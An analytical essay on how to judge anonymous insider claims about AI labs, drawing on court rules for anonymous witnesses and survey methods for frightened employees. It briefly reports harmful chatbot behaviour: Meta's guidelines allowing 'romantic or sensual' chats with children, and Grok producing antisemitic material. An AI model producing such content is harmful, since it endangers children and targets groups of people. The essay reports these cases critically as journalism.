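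Firms with more hotline reports faced fewer lawsuits, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the number of reports simply reflected the amount of wrongdoing. The result fits the idea that managers who hear about problems early can fix them, but the study can't show that the reports caused the difference. Firms with more reports were also more profitable and had stronger corporate governance, so good management may explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch couldn't read the text of the reports, so they couldn't tell a firm that fixed its problems from one that quietly paid people off before they could sue.

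Still, a lab shouldn't assume that few hotline reports mean few problems. NAVEX's median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. A lab with 4,000 staff would get about 66 a year at that rate, and if it got two, its board should ask whether people trust the hotline or know that it exists. Even 66 reports might reveal little about AI safety, since nearly half of the reports in NAVEX's data concern workplace conduct, such as rudeness to colleagues.

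### Anonymous claims about AI labs

No hotline company publishes outcomes for AI labs, so the evidence comes mostly from the press. The 16 cases in AIWI's database of anonymous disclosures are the ones it classed as AI safety cases, out of 30 it selected from March 2025 to February 2026. AIWI wants to show insiders what speaking up can achieve, so it has reason to prefer cases that had consequences.

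Most of these insiders were probably confidential rather than anonymous sources, because reporters normally know whom they are quoting. Reporters can also drop a source who seems unreliable before publishing, while a hotline has to log every report. NAVEX's 34% therefore can't serve as an estimate of how many of the 16 stories are true.

For each case, AIWI lists who the insiders were and what the story led to. A story can have large effects without being accurate, and some of those effects may have had other causes. For example, AIWI attributes a French police raid on xAI's offices to a Washington Post article about the company's chatbot, Grok. The raid came days after the article, but police may have been planning it for much longer.

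The strongest of the 16 cases is about Meta. In August 2025, Horwitz reported for Reuters on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages. It set out what chatbot behavior Meta's staff and contractors should accept, and allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. AIWI attributes the disclosure to an anonymous Meta employee.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them, which it did after Reuters asked about them. A reader therefore doesn't need to know who leaked the document or why, since even if an employee leaked it out of a grudge against Meta, that wouldn't change the rules in it.

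Meta's confirmation left other questions open. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, but that doesn't show whether any of them had read the examples about children. The document also can't show how often chatbots behaved this way. The day after the article appeared, US senator Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta had "acknowledged the veracity of these reports" (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). His wording blurs the difference between confirming a document and accepting that it described company policy. Hawley also told Meta to preserve its records, and those could help answer the remaining questions.

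An admission by xAI also confirmed part of its employees' account. The employees disclosed how changes to Grok's instructions had led it to produce antisemitic material, and according to AIWI, xAI's lawyers told US lawmakers that "deprecated instructions" were to blame.

### Eight people and no document

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to assess new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but had only days for a newer model, o3.

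METR has described its own access to OpenAI's models, so we can compare the two accounts. It wrote that its evaluation of o3 was done "in a relatively short time" and that more effort would probably have revealed stronger abilities (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). The Decoder reported that the evaluation lasted three weeks, which is far shorter than six months but clearly longer than "days".

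Both accounts could be right if OpenAI gave some testers less time than METR. The insiders also said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the versions it released. METR's account supports this for one model, GPT-4.5, because METR received an earlier version a week before the release.

METR's statements support the Financial Times's claim that testing was rushed, but not its most striking number, so AIWI is only partly right that METR "corroborated" the story. The statements may also not be independent of the story. The Financial Times described the experience of outside testing groups as well as OpenAI's staff, so its eight sources could have included people who worked with METR.

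When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson didn't address the figure but pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for catastrophic risks. Shorter tests aren't always worse, since automated tools can do in a day what once took people weeks. But according to AIWI, the testers were worried because they had found some dangerous abilities only two months into the earlier six-month period. A test lasting a few days might miss abilities like those.

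The eight people may also have known less about the whole process than a reader would expect from eight sources. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and wrote, "I could never really tell what we had promised". If that was common, each of the eight could have described their own rushed test accurately without knowing what other teams were doing.

### Single sources and denials

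Some of the stories rest on one person's account, including the report about OpenAI's leak-tracing tool and a story about xAI's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. In the xAI story, a former Pentagon contracting official said that the company had been a late addition under the Trump administration and that nobody had been considering it before March 2025. The story also quoted unnamed defence analysts, but analysts can judge whether a contract looks unusual without knowing how officials awarded it.

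The official's account is still more useful than a general complaint about favouritism because it includes a date, so someone could check whether Pentagon records from before March 2025 mention xAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded answers from the Pentagon, but AIWI reports no reply that settles the point. Until someone produces the records, readers have only one former official's account to rely on.

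AIWI's list mentions only one denial, from a government agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency denied an April 2025 Reuters report that Trump officials had told EPA managers that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using Grok to scan staff messages for hostility to Trump or Musk.

Reuters spoke to nearly 20 people with knowledge of DOGE's work, but that was for the whole article, and many of them may have known nothing about Grok. The managers' account of the monitoring was also second-hand. They heard about it from officials, who might have been describing a real programme or exaggerating to frighten people. One manager warned staff to be careful what they said, so the claim could have silenced employees even if nobody was reading their messages. The EPA's denial may have been accurate, or the person who issued it may not have known what DOGE was doing.

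None of the 16 entries describes a claim that somebody later disproved, but this is weak evidence that anonymous stories are reliable, because AIWI chose the cases itself rather than following a random sample. To estimate how often anonymous claims about labs are wrong, someone would have to collect every such claim from a given year, including the forgotten ones, and find out how each turned out. Unsupported claims do circulate, as the New Yorker's reporters found when they looked into the rumours about Altman's private life.

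An anonymous claim can also be partly wrong in ways that only a named witness can correct. According to AIWI's entry on a Wall Street Journal story, Altman told OpenAI's board that the legal department had approved GPT-4 Turbo, which a lawyer denied. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had told her a new model didn't need a safety review. Misleading the directors who supervise him is a different accusation from misleading a colleague. The mistake may be AIWI's rather than the newspaper's, but the testimony still gave readers a named person and a specific conversation to ask about. Altman has rejected the testimony that depicts him as dishonest.

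### Authors nobody can check

In November 2023, while Altman was out as OpenAI's CEO, Musk shared on X an unsigned letter to the company's board from people who described themselves as former employees. They accused Altman and Greg Brockman of deceit and manipulation and asked the board to extend its investigation back to 2018.

The anonymous letter that Musk shared came with no documents, and a reader could not tell whether one person had written it or a dozen, or whether any of them had worked at OpenAI. Musk had fallen out with Altman, so his sharing it did not make it more credible. Former employees who feared retaliation might have written such a letter, but someone who wanted to damage Altman that week could have written much the same thing. Its likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and reading it should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

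Murati, Sutskever and Dario Amodei have since made similar accusations under their own names or in notes that reporters obtained. This makes the letter's general complaint more plausible but doesn't prove that former employees wrote the letter, because anyone who had heard gossip about OpenAI could have made the same complaint. A detail that only an insider could have known in 2023, and that records later confirmed, would be much better evidence.

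Readers had slightly more information for judging the anonymous quotations that Gladstone AI published in March 2024. The US State Department had commissioned this small company to report on the dangers of advanced AI, and the company talked to more than 200 people, including staff at the leading labs. It knew whom it was quoting, so these were confidential sources. One of them, at a well-known lab, thought making a particular future model freely available would be "horribly bad".

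Some lab staff also gave Gladstone private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The estimates ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone warned that they were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened. That is only weak evidence against even the highest estimate, because a 20% risk still leaves an 80% chance of no incident. A reader who had thought a 20% risk and a near-zero risk equally likely should now put the probability that the 20% figure was right at about 44%, down from 50%.

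The quotations are now useful mainly as a record of what some insiders would say in private in early 2024. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they discussed. The speakers may also have changed their minds or employers, and nobody can ask them because they are anonymous. By 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were openly making equally alarming statements, so readers need anonymous quotations much less than they did in 2024 to learn what lab staff think about extinction.

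### What makes a report checkable?

A document is the most useful thing an anonymous source can supply because, as the Meta case shows, the evidence no longer depends on the source's honesty. A reporter still has to check whether the document is genuine, current and complete. Asking the company about an exact passage often helps. If the company confirms the passage but disputes its meaning, only the interpretation remains in dispute. If it answers a different question, readers learn little, but that doesn't amount to a confession.

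Dates and model names make a claim easier to test, even without a document. "OpenAI rushes its testing" is hard to prove or disprove. But if a source says that testers received a certain model on a Monday and had to finish by Friday, other testers can check the dates against their calendars.

An article should also show how many of its sources are independent witnesses. Instead of citing "eight people familiar with the matter," a reporter could write that "three people who ran the tests" gave the same account and that five others had heard about it. This usually wouldn't expose anyone, and it would keep readers from mistaking the five secondhand accounts for independent confirmation.

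It also helps if the recipient knows who sent the report, because a reporter can then go back to the source with the company's denial. If the report is unsigned, the reporter can do this only if its author left a way to reply. Readers can't do these checks themselves, so they have to rely on the reporter to have done them and dropped any claims that failed.

### Details that identify the source

Reporters have to decide how much to reveal about who their source is. Imagine a lab with 3,000 employees, where five people attended a meeting on 12 May at which a manager cut a safety test from ten days to two. A reporter who has talked to one of the five could describe her in several ways:

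| Description in the article | Employees it could fit | What a reader learns about the source |
|---|---|---|
| "A person familiar with the matter" | 3,000, plus outsiders | Almost nothing |
| "An employee" | 3,000 | She works at the lab |
| "A member of the safety team" | 60 | She probably understands the test |
| "Someone who was at the meeting" | 5 | She heard the decision herself |

Calling the source "a person familiar with the matter" does little to hide her from her manager, even though the vaguest description appears to protect her best. The company knows which five people were at the meeting and can look for her among them. The label mainly hides her from readers, who had no way of harming her.

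The leaker of Meta's chatbot rules was probably safer, because staff and contractors worked from that document and many people could presumably have copied it. An insider who can choose what to disclose is therefore safer with a document that hundreds of colleagues can open than with a remark that four of them heard. She might also wait until news of the decision has spread through the company, although by then the lab may have released the model.

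To stay anonymous, a reporter may have to remove details from the claim itself. For example, "On 12 May a manager cut this model's safety test from ten days to two" becomes "managers have shortened some safety tests". The second version protects the source much better, but readers can't tell whether it describes a serious lapse or a routine schedule change. The company can reply that it adjusts its tests all the time, which may be true but doesn't answer the original accusation.

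Removing details from a report is also unfair to a company that has done nothing wrong. The company could disprove a false claim that a manager shortened a test on 12 May by producing the meeting minutes or the test results, but it can't prove that no manager has ever shortened a test.

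## What have courts learned about frightened witnesses?

Courts may let a frightened witness testify from behind a screen, under a false name or through a written statement. But the less the accused can learn and ask about the witness's account, the less safely a conviction can rest on it. A reporter who keeps details vague to protect a source makes the same tradeoff. Judges have had to make rules for it, because a mistake can imprison an innocent person or let a dangerous one avoid trial by scaring witnesses. These rules come from cases of murder, stabbing and robbery, so they only partly apply to AI labs.

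### What protection costs

When the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime launched its guidance on protecting witnesses, its director, Antonio Maria Costa, said that human trafficking cases often go unprosecuted because there are no witnesses (UNODC, 2008). Protection can be as simple as a police escort to the courtroom, a stay in a safe house or a video link, according to a summary of UNODC's *Good Practices for the Protection of Witnesses in Criminal Proceedings* (2008). For a witness pursued by a powerful gang, it can mean a secret address and a new identity.

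| Protection | What the accused can't do | What the court loses |
|---|---|---|
| Escort or safe house | Reach the witness before the trial | Very little |
| Screen or video link | Face the witness in person | Some of the pressure to tell the truth in front of the accused |
| Withheld name | Find out who the witness is | Questions about grudges, past lies and links to the case |
| Written statement | Question the witness at the trial | Any answers beyond what the statement contains |
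| New identity | Find the witness afterwards | Very little, but the witness has received something valuable |

The US Marshals Service, which runs the American relocation programme, says it has protected more than 19,000 witnesses and relatives since 1971, and that nobody who followed its rules has been harmed under its active protection. The second claim leaves out people who broke the rules, perhaps by phoning home, and people who left the programme or turned it down.

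The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, wants witness protection teams to be fully independent of investigators and prosecutors. Otherwise the officials who want a witness's testimony could also decide whether that witness gets a new home. PACE also found that Europe's protection schemes differ widely, especially in how small countries relocate criminals who cooperate with the authorities.

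### Three witnesses without names

A London jury convicted Iain Davis of shooting two men dead after an all-night party. Only three witnesses identified him as the gunman. Lloyd, a British peer and former judge, wrote in The Spectator that they testified behind screens and under false names, with their voices distorted, and that Davis's lawyer could not ask anything that might reveal who they were.

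The defence lawyer could ask the witnesses what they had seen, but not who they were or what contact they had had with Davis, so the questioning could not reveal whether any of them held an old grudge against him.

In June 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled unanimously that the trial had been unfair. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Anonymous Witnesses and the Right to a Fair Trial*, the court held that no conviction should rest solely or decisively on anonymous witnesses. Eight days later the government announced emergency legislation, and Parliament passed the *Criminal Evidence (Witness Anonymity) Act 2008*. Lloyd called the new law part of a "gradual usurpation" of British liberties.

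A 2009 law then required judges considering anonymity to ask whether the witness's evidence might be the sole or decisive evidence against the defendant. Under English law, a prosecutor may also be able to withhold a witness's name or read out an absent witness's statement, but can't do both for the same witness, as the European Court of Human Rights noted in a judgment available on lagen.nu.

When a newspaper quotes an unnamed source, readers can almost never find out who the source is or question them. An English jury would never hear evidence of that kind, but readers don't have to ignore it, since they aren't sending anyone to prison.

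### When the witness won't come to court

The same European judgment, *Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. United Kingdom* (2011), concerned two men whom English juries had convicted with the help of written statements from absent witnesses. For each trial, the European court asked whether there was a good reason for the witness's absence, how much of the case rested on the statement, and whether anything made up for the defence's inability to question the witness.

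A patient accused Imad Al-Khawaja, a doctor, of indecently assaulting her during a private consultation, and she died before the trial. The trial judge accepted that there would be no case on that charge without her statement.

But she had told two friends about the assault soon afterwards, and both testified. A second patient described a very similar assault and answered the defence's questions in court. There was no evidence that the two patients had colluded. The Strasbourg judges thought it would be hard to imagine stronger support for an accusation about something that happened in private, and they found the trial fair.

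Ali Tahery's case concerned a stabbing whose victim had not seen the attacker. At first, nobody at the scene claimed to have seen Tahery stab the victim. Two days later, a witness whom the judgment calls T told police that he had seen Tahery do it. But T was too frightened to testify, even behind a screen.

The trial judge heard from T and a police officer about this fear, accepted that it was genuine and let the prosecution read out T's statement. He also carefully warned the jury about relying on it. The Strasbourg judges agreed that T had a good reason to stay away but found the trial unfair, because nobody else could say who had used the knife.

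Tahery's lawyers said they would have asked T why he hadn't spoken to the police that night, how good a view he had of a very quick incident, whether he knew the other men there, and whether he had any reason to protect them. A warning to the jury couldn't supply the answers. Similarly, when a newspaper notes that it could not verify a claim, readers learn to be careful but get no help in deciding whether the claim is true.

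The British government argued against any strict rule that a conviction can't rest on an untested statement. It said such a rule would encourage people to intimidate witnesses, especially when only one had been brave enough to come forward, and would lead courts to exclude reliable evidence just because it was important.

The Strasbourg judges accepted part of this. They ruled that relying on a decisive statement doesn't automatically make a trial unfair, but that the safeguards must be stronger the more the case depends on it. They counted a statement as decisive if it was likely to determine the outcome, which becomes less likely as the other evidence gets stronger.

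They also defined fear fairly broadly. A witness doesn't need to have received a threat from the defendant, and fear of losing money can be relevant as well as fear of violence. But the trial court has to find objective grounds for the fear, supported by evidence, and consider milder measures before excusing the witness altogether.

*Schatschaschwili v. Germany* shows what can go wrong when nobody prepares for a witness being unavailable at trial. A German court sentenced a man to nine and a half years in prison for two robberies. For one of them, it relied particularly on the two victims' statements to police, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Schatschaschwili v. Germany (referral)* (2014). The victims did not testify, and the court read out their statements instead.

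The Strasbourg judges found the trial unfair in 2015 because the defence never had a chance to question the victims. Even the dissenters, whose opinion is on Lexploria, agreed that the victims had a good reason to stay away. The authorities could have arranged for a defence lawyer to take part in an early interview, and they had recorded no such interview on video.

### Who caused the fear?

If the defendant or his associates frightened a witness away, the European Court of Human Rights lets the prosecution use the witness's statement even when it is the only evidence. The defendant loses the right to complain that he couldn't question the witness, because otherwise he would benefit from the threat.

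A defendant keeps the right to question a witness whose fear is more general, such as fear based on the defendant's reputation, his friends or stories about other trials. If every such fear took away that right, an innocent man with frightening friends would be easier to convict than one without.

This rule is based on fairness, not accuracy. A defendant's threat is some evidence that the witness knows something damaging. But the witness could still be wrong about who committed the crime, and cross-examination might have revealed that. A court that admits the statement accepts a risk of error and decides that the defendant should bear it because he made the threat.

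American courts are stricter about absent witnesses. Since 2004 the US Supreme Court has barred prosecutors from using "testimonial" statements, such as formal complaints to police, unless the defendant has had a chance to cross-examine the person who made them. The rule applies no matter how reliable the statement seems, but a defendant can forfeit its protection by frightening the witness away.

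*Giles v. California* tested how far the exception goes. Dwayne Giles shot and killed his former girlfriend, Brenda Avie, and claimed self-defence. A few weeks earlier, Avie had told police that Giles choked her, punched her and threatened to kill her, according to Quimbee's *Giles v. California*. The trial court let the jury hear her account. The question was whether Giles could object that Avie wasn't there to answer questions when he had killed her.

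The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled 6–3 for Giles in June 2008 (SCOTUSblog's *Giles v. California*). The majority held that a defendant forfeits the right only if he meant to stop the witness from testifying, and the California courts hadn't considered why Giles killed Avie. It sent the case back to them, adding that earlier abuse or threats meant to keep a victim from seeking help would be highly relevant to his intent. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought it should be enough that the defendant's wrongdoing caused the witness's absence.

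An executive who dismisses a critic for an unrelated reason may likewise silence her without meaning to. To judge his intent, a board would look for the same kind of evidence a court would, such as an earlier warning not to talk to auditors. But proof may be hard to get. The UK Supreme Court has called it notoriously difficult to be certain that a defendant threatened a witness, and most threats in court cases are cruder than anything a careful executive would say.

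### The case that ended without a verdict

More than a thousand people died in the violence that followed Kenya's December 2007 election. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tried William Ruto, who was Kenya's deputy president for most of the proceedings, and Joshua Sang, a radio presenter, for crimes against humanity. JURIST's *ICC dismisses case against Kenya deputy president* (2016) reported that both denied the charges.

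In the Ruto case at the International Criminal Court, the prosecution said in one filing that at least 16 of its original 42 witnesses had withdrawn and cited threats, intimidation or fear of reprisals (JusticeInfo's *Allow 'pre-intimidation testimony' in Ruto ICC case*). The prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, gave the final count as 17 in *Statement of the Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court* (2016). She described anonymous bloggers who guessed at the identities of protected witnesses, and politicians who called the witnesses liars at public prayer rallies.

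Other witnesses testified but took back what they had told investigators. The trial judges found that somebody had improperly interfered with at least four witnesses, and that some of them had helped to bribe others. They let the prosecution use five witnesses' earlier statements. In February 2016 the appeals judges excluded all five statements, because the rule that allowed them was new and the court could not apply it retroactively. The appeals judges did not overturn the finding of interference.

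A retraction usually counts against an accusation, but pressure on the witness can make it nearly useless as evidence. As an invented example, suppose a judge is 80% confident that a witness's first account is true. Without pressure, 5% of truthful accusers and 40% of false ones would retract, so a retraction should lower the judge's confidence to 33%. If threats and bribes raise those rates to 60% and 70%, a retraction should lower it only to 77%. However, the account is still untested, and even 80% confidence is too low to convict.

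On 5 April 2016, after 157 days of trial and 30 prosecution witnesses, two of the three judges ended the case before the defence had to present its own. The three disagreed about why the case was weak, or whether it was:

| Judge | Was there enough evidence to go on? | Preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Fremr | No | Normally an acquittal, but he agreed to leave the case open |
| Chile Eboe-Osuji | No, but interference might explain why | A mistrial |
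| Olga Herrera Carbuccia | Yes | Continue the trial |

Fremr explained his reasons in the ICC's *Decision on Defence Applications for Judgments of Acquittal* (2016). The prosecution alleged that Ruto and Sang had called for violence in speeches and broadcasts. Kenyan media had covered the election heavily, yet the prosecution produced no recording or press report of such a call, only witnesses who said they had heard it. Some of them recalled coded language, which Fremr thought they could easily have misunderstood.

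This was a good test because threats can explain why a witness doesn't come to court, but they less easily explain why none of the many journalists at the rallies recorded the words. Fear therefore probably doesn't account for all of the weakness in the case.

Eboe-Osuji agreed with Fremr's assessment of the evidence but could not tell how strong the case would have been if witnesses had felt free to speak. He was "not confident" that the pressure hadn't kept people away or changed what they said. He also thought an acquittal would reward the people who had interfered and encourage others to copy them.

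Neither judge blamed Ruto or Sang for the interference. The prosecution acknowledged having no evidence that either man had instructed or encouraged it. Eboe-Osuji wrote that such evidence might have suggested a guilty conscience, but without that evidence, the interference counted neither for nor against them. Fremr said only that the two "did profit from the interference".

Eboe-Osuji also objected to pressure that wasn't aimed at any particular witness. Kenya's government had campaigned against the court during the trial, and its parliament had voted to leave it. He accepted that this might have been lawful and not meant to frighten anyone, but thought it was reasonably likely to intimidate witnesses. He worried less about the people who had campaigned for a conviction, because they were mostly powerless, while an ordinary Kenyan witness would have had to defy the government.

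The ICC judges dropped the charges against Ruto and Sang "without prejudice" instead of acquitting them, so that prosecutors could bring the charges again if they found new evidence. An acquittal would have stopped the court from trying the two men again for the same conduct. Both men kept the presumption of innocence.

Opinio Juris' *The Ruto Trial Chamber Invents the Mistrial Without Prejudice* (2016) criticised this outcome, though it considered the allegations of intimidation well founded. The ICC's rules do not mention mistrials. If the defence had called no witnesses and asked for a verdict, the judges would presumably have had to acquit on the evidence they had. Instead, Ruto and Sang could be tried again because of interference that nobody had linked to them.

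That trial never took place. The ICC closed its Kenya investigation in November 2023, by which time Ruto was president. It had charged three other people with interfering with witnesses. One of them, the lawyer Paul Gicheru, pleaded not guilty and died before a verdict (JusticeInfo's *ICC drops case against deceased Kenyan lawyer*). The court was still pursuing the other two in December 2025, according to allAfrica's *ICC Closes Kenya Case but Pursuing 2 Fugitives for Witness Tampering* (2025).

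A company's internal inquiry can also close because witnesses stopped cooperating. An executive under investigation can then fairly say that nobody proved anything, but not that the inquiry cleared him.

### Witnesses with something to gain

Prosecutors can also overcome a witness's fear by offering a reward. PACE recommends that governments consider reduced sentences for insiders who help fight organised crime or terrorism. But such rewards may also attract people who know nothing.

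*The Snitch System*, a report published in the mid-2000s by the Center on Wrongful Convictions at Northwestern University, examined the cases of 111 people sentenced to death in the United States since the 1970s and later exonerated. In 51 of the cases, the conviction rested at least partly on false testimony from a witness with an incentive to lie, often a prisoner who claimed to have heard a confession.

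The report covered only convictions later found to be wrong, so it left out every informant who helped convict a guilty person. Its 46% figure is therefore not the share of rewarded witnesses who lie, but it does show that juries can believe such witnesses when a life is at stake.

Offering a reward to many people makes the problem worse. Suppose a suspect who has confessed to nobody shares a jail with 50 prisoners, and each has a 3% chance of inventing a confession in return for a shorter sentence. The chance that at least one will invent a confession is 78%. A jury that hears only from the one who came forward may find him convincing, particularly if he picked up real details of the crime from a newspaper or an interviewer.

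Telling jurors about a witness's deal may not help much. In 2008, Jeffrey Neuschatz and colleagues gave mock jurors trial transcripts in which a witness reported the defendant's confession. Some transcripts revealed that the witness had received an incentive, but this made no difference to the verdicts. Jurors at a real trial might respond differently, since a lawyer could spend an hour on the deal, but the result suggests that disclosure alone is a weak safeguard.

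AI insiders rarely get this kind of bargain. Government awards for whistleblowers generally depend on the authorities winning a case, which makes an invented story less profitable. A former employee might still gain from a book, a lawsuit or a rival company's success.

Staff who own company shares can gain more by saying that everything is fine. Outsiders tend to ask about motives only when somebody makes an accusation, but they should also ask when somebody reassures them.

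### Using the rules at a lab

Suppose an engineer tells a lab's board that an executive cancelled a safety test, but she won't let the board tell him her name. A board that followed the courts' example would first ask what she fears and whether anything supports that fear, such as a remark he made or his power to block her share grant.

The board would then work out how much of the case depends on her. If the test log stops on the second day and another engineer separately remembers the executive's order, the case looks like Al-Khawaja's. If her account is the only evidence, it looks like Tahery's, and the board should keep investigating before it punishes anyone.

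The board can also get the executive's questions answered without bringing the two together. An independent interviewer could ask her how she learned of the order, who else could have given it, and whether she would benefit if he left. The interviewer should do this early and keep a recording, since she may later resign or sign an agreement that makes her reluctant to talk. The executive should have a chance to answer the substance of the accusation, even if he never learns who made it.

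A board has more options than a criminal court, which must either convict someone or not. It can respond to an untested report by rerunning the test or delaying a launch for a week, without deciding whether the executive did anything wrong. A board would be foolish to ignore a plausible warning about a dangerous model because the evidence couldn't support a criminal conviction. The courts' strictness makes more sense when the board is deciding whether to dismiss the executive.

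The distinction between threats and general fear is harder to apply at work than in court. A defendant normally has no lawful power over a witness, so any attempt to exert power is easy to notice. An executive decides on pay, promotions and projects every day, and employees can be afraid of him even if he has done nothing to frighten them. A board that requires proof of a threat before protecting employees will therefore protect very few of them.

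AI employees mostly fear for their careers, not their lives. This makes some protection cheaper, because a company can guarantee someone's shares or pay for a lawyer, neither of which would help a witness threatened by a gang. But it also rules out a new identity, the strongest protection courts have, because a researcher would lose the name, publications and reputation among a few hundred colleagues that their career depends on. They could move to another lab, but as with a witness relocated within a small country, people would probably still know who they were.

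Courts can also order people to testify. A subpoena gives a nervous witness an excuse to talk, since nobody can fairly accuse her of volunteering. In his deposition in Musk's lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever said far more about his memo than he had ever said in public. A board can require its current staff to answer questions, but it usually can't compel people who have left.

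## Can surveys get honest answers from frightened employees?

Frightened employees answer a survey more honestly if they can credibly deny having complained. When researchers tested this at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, the share of workers who reported physical harassment by a supervisor nearly quadrupled. The method shows how common a problem is but not which complaints are real, so a company can't fairly dismiss a manager based on the results. No AI lab is known to have used it.

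### Why a promise of anonymity can fail

Suppose a lab surveys a team of six without asking for names, and the results show that one person was told by the manager to leave a bad test result out of a report. The manager can identify that person because he knows whom he told. A bigger team wouldn't help if he gave the instruction to only one person. Background questions can also identify people, since job title, sex and length of service may together describe a single employee. And if all six complain, the manager knows how everyone answered.

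Employees may give false answers even when a surveyor keeps a promise of confidentiality. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) argues that people distort their answers when they have somebody in mind who might care about the answer, think that person could find it out, think they know which answer that person wants, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. The last three conditions are beliefs about someone else, and employees can hold them even when they are wrong.

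A company's response to a survey, like an audit, can reveal who complained. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) counts this as a kind of leak and calls leaks "inevitable even under ideal governance." Some survey methods therefore try to protect respondents even if their recorded answers get out.

### Randomised response and list experiments

The oldest of these methods is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In one version, each employee privately rolls a die before answering "Has your manager threatened you?" Anyone who rolls a one or a two has to say "yes", and everyone else tells the truth. An employee's "yes" may mean only that they rolled a one or a two. The surveyor knows that about a third of people had to say "yes", and can subtract them from the total.

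The weakness is that nobody can check the die, so a nervous employee whose roll requires a "yes" can say "no". Suppose that 20% of staff have received threats, but half of the people whose roll requires a "yes" say "no". Only 30% of all answers will then be "yes", less than the third that the die alone should have produced. The usual formula would put the share of threatened staff at minus 5%.

Disobedience also removes the protection. If managers know that staff without a complaint always say "no", they can treat each "yes" as a real complaint, and people with real complaints will stop saying "yes" too. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) concludes that in theory randomised response is no better than a direct question where people fear retaliation. Chassang and Zehnder's 2019 working paper of the same title reports that laboratory participants drifted towards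 this result once they could learn from how others had behaved. Randomised response may still help in a large one-off survey, where people have less chance to learn.

A list experiment can hide individual answers without a die. Half of a lab's staff see four ordinary statements, such as "I have changed teams at least once". The other half see the same four and a sensitive one, such as "A manager has told me to cut short a safety test". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.0, the sensitive statement is true of about 20% of staff. Only people who report that all five are true reveal that the sensitive one applies to them.

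Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of Kenyans about the 2007 election. The list experiment and the direct question gave similar figures for how many people had received money from a party or politician, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher figure for how many had let the money influence their vote. People were apparently willing to admit taking the money but not being influenced by it.

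List experiments need very large samples, because only half of the respondents see the sensitive statement and the other statements add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a typical list experiment needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, guessed on The Cognitive Revolution that only a few thousand people in the world are in a position to see the most serious problems at AI labs.

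### Garbling

Garbling adds the random error after people have answered, so it doesn't depend on their following instructions. In the version that Boudreau and colleagues call "hard garbling", the survey software keeps every "yes" but changes a known share of "no" answers to "yes".

Suppose 1,000 employees answer, 200 of them truthfully say "yes", and the software changes 20% of the "no" answers. It will turn about 160 of the 800 "no" answers into "yes", so the records will show 360, or 36%. Anyone who knows the 20% figure can work backwards:

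true rate = (share recorded as "yes" − share of "no" answers changed) ÷ (1 − share of "no" answers changed)

Here that is (0.36 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 20%, which is correct. But a "yes" doesn't show that the person complained, because 160 of the 360 people recorded as "yes" never did.

The protection isn't complete. A manager who stole the records would learn that each person with a "yes" had a 56% chance of having complained, up from 20% before he looked. The protection is also weakest where the problem is most common, because fewer "no" answers are left to change. Where the problem is rare, people are much safer but the results become less precise:

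| True share who would say "yes" | Chance that a recorded "yes" is real | People needed to match 1,000 direct answers, if the software changes each "no" by chance | People needed if the software fixes the number of changes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 13,500 | 1,250 |
| 20% | 56% | 2,250 | 1,250 |
| 60% | 88% | 1,420 | 1,250 |

In the last column, the software picks exactly one in five respondents beforehand and records a "yes" for each of them, whatever they say. This removes most of the random variation. The guide to safely-report, a garbling tool, points out that this method also guarantees some false complaints in a small group, where changing each answer by chance might change none.

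But a fixed number lets a manager infer more. If he knows that the software picked exactly one person in a team of five, and the records show three complaints, he can tell that at least two are real.

### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling on 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer. Interviewers phoned the workers and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened them, physically harmed them or sexually harassed them in the past year. The questions named specific acts, such as slapping, rather than asking about "harassment". The researchers randomly assigned some workers to the garbled version, which used a garbling rate of 20%.

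They also tested two other ways to make people feel safer. Some interviewers spent extra time building trust, and some left out the questions about the worker's supervisor and production team.

The results for garbling come from slides, also titled *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024):

| Type of mistreatment | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with garbling, in percentage points | Relative increase |
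|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 (± 4.2) | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 (± 3.7) | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 (± 3.8) | 271% |

The margins of error are wide. The true increase in reports of physical harassment could be anywhere from about 45% to about 530%. Still, chance is unlikely to explain all three increases.

Neither building trust nor leaving out the team questions had a clear effect on its own. In an earlier draft, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) found that leaving out the team questions greatly increased reports of physical harassment, but the effect was weaker in the 2023 version, which included slightly more workers. The effects of garbling were similar in both versions.

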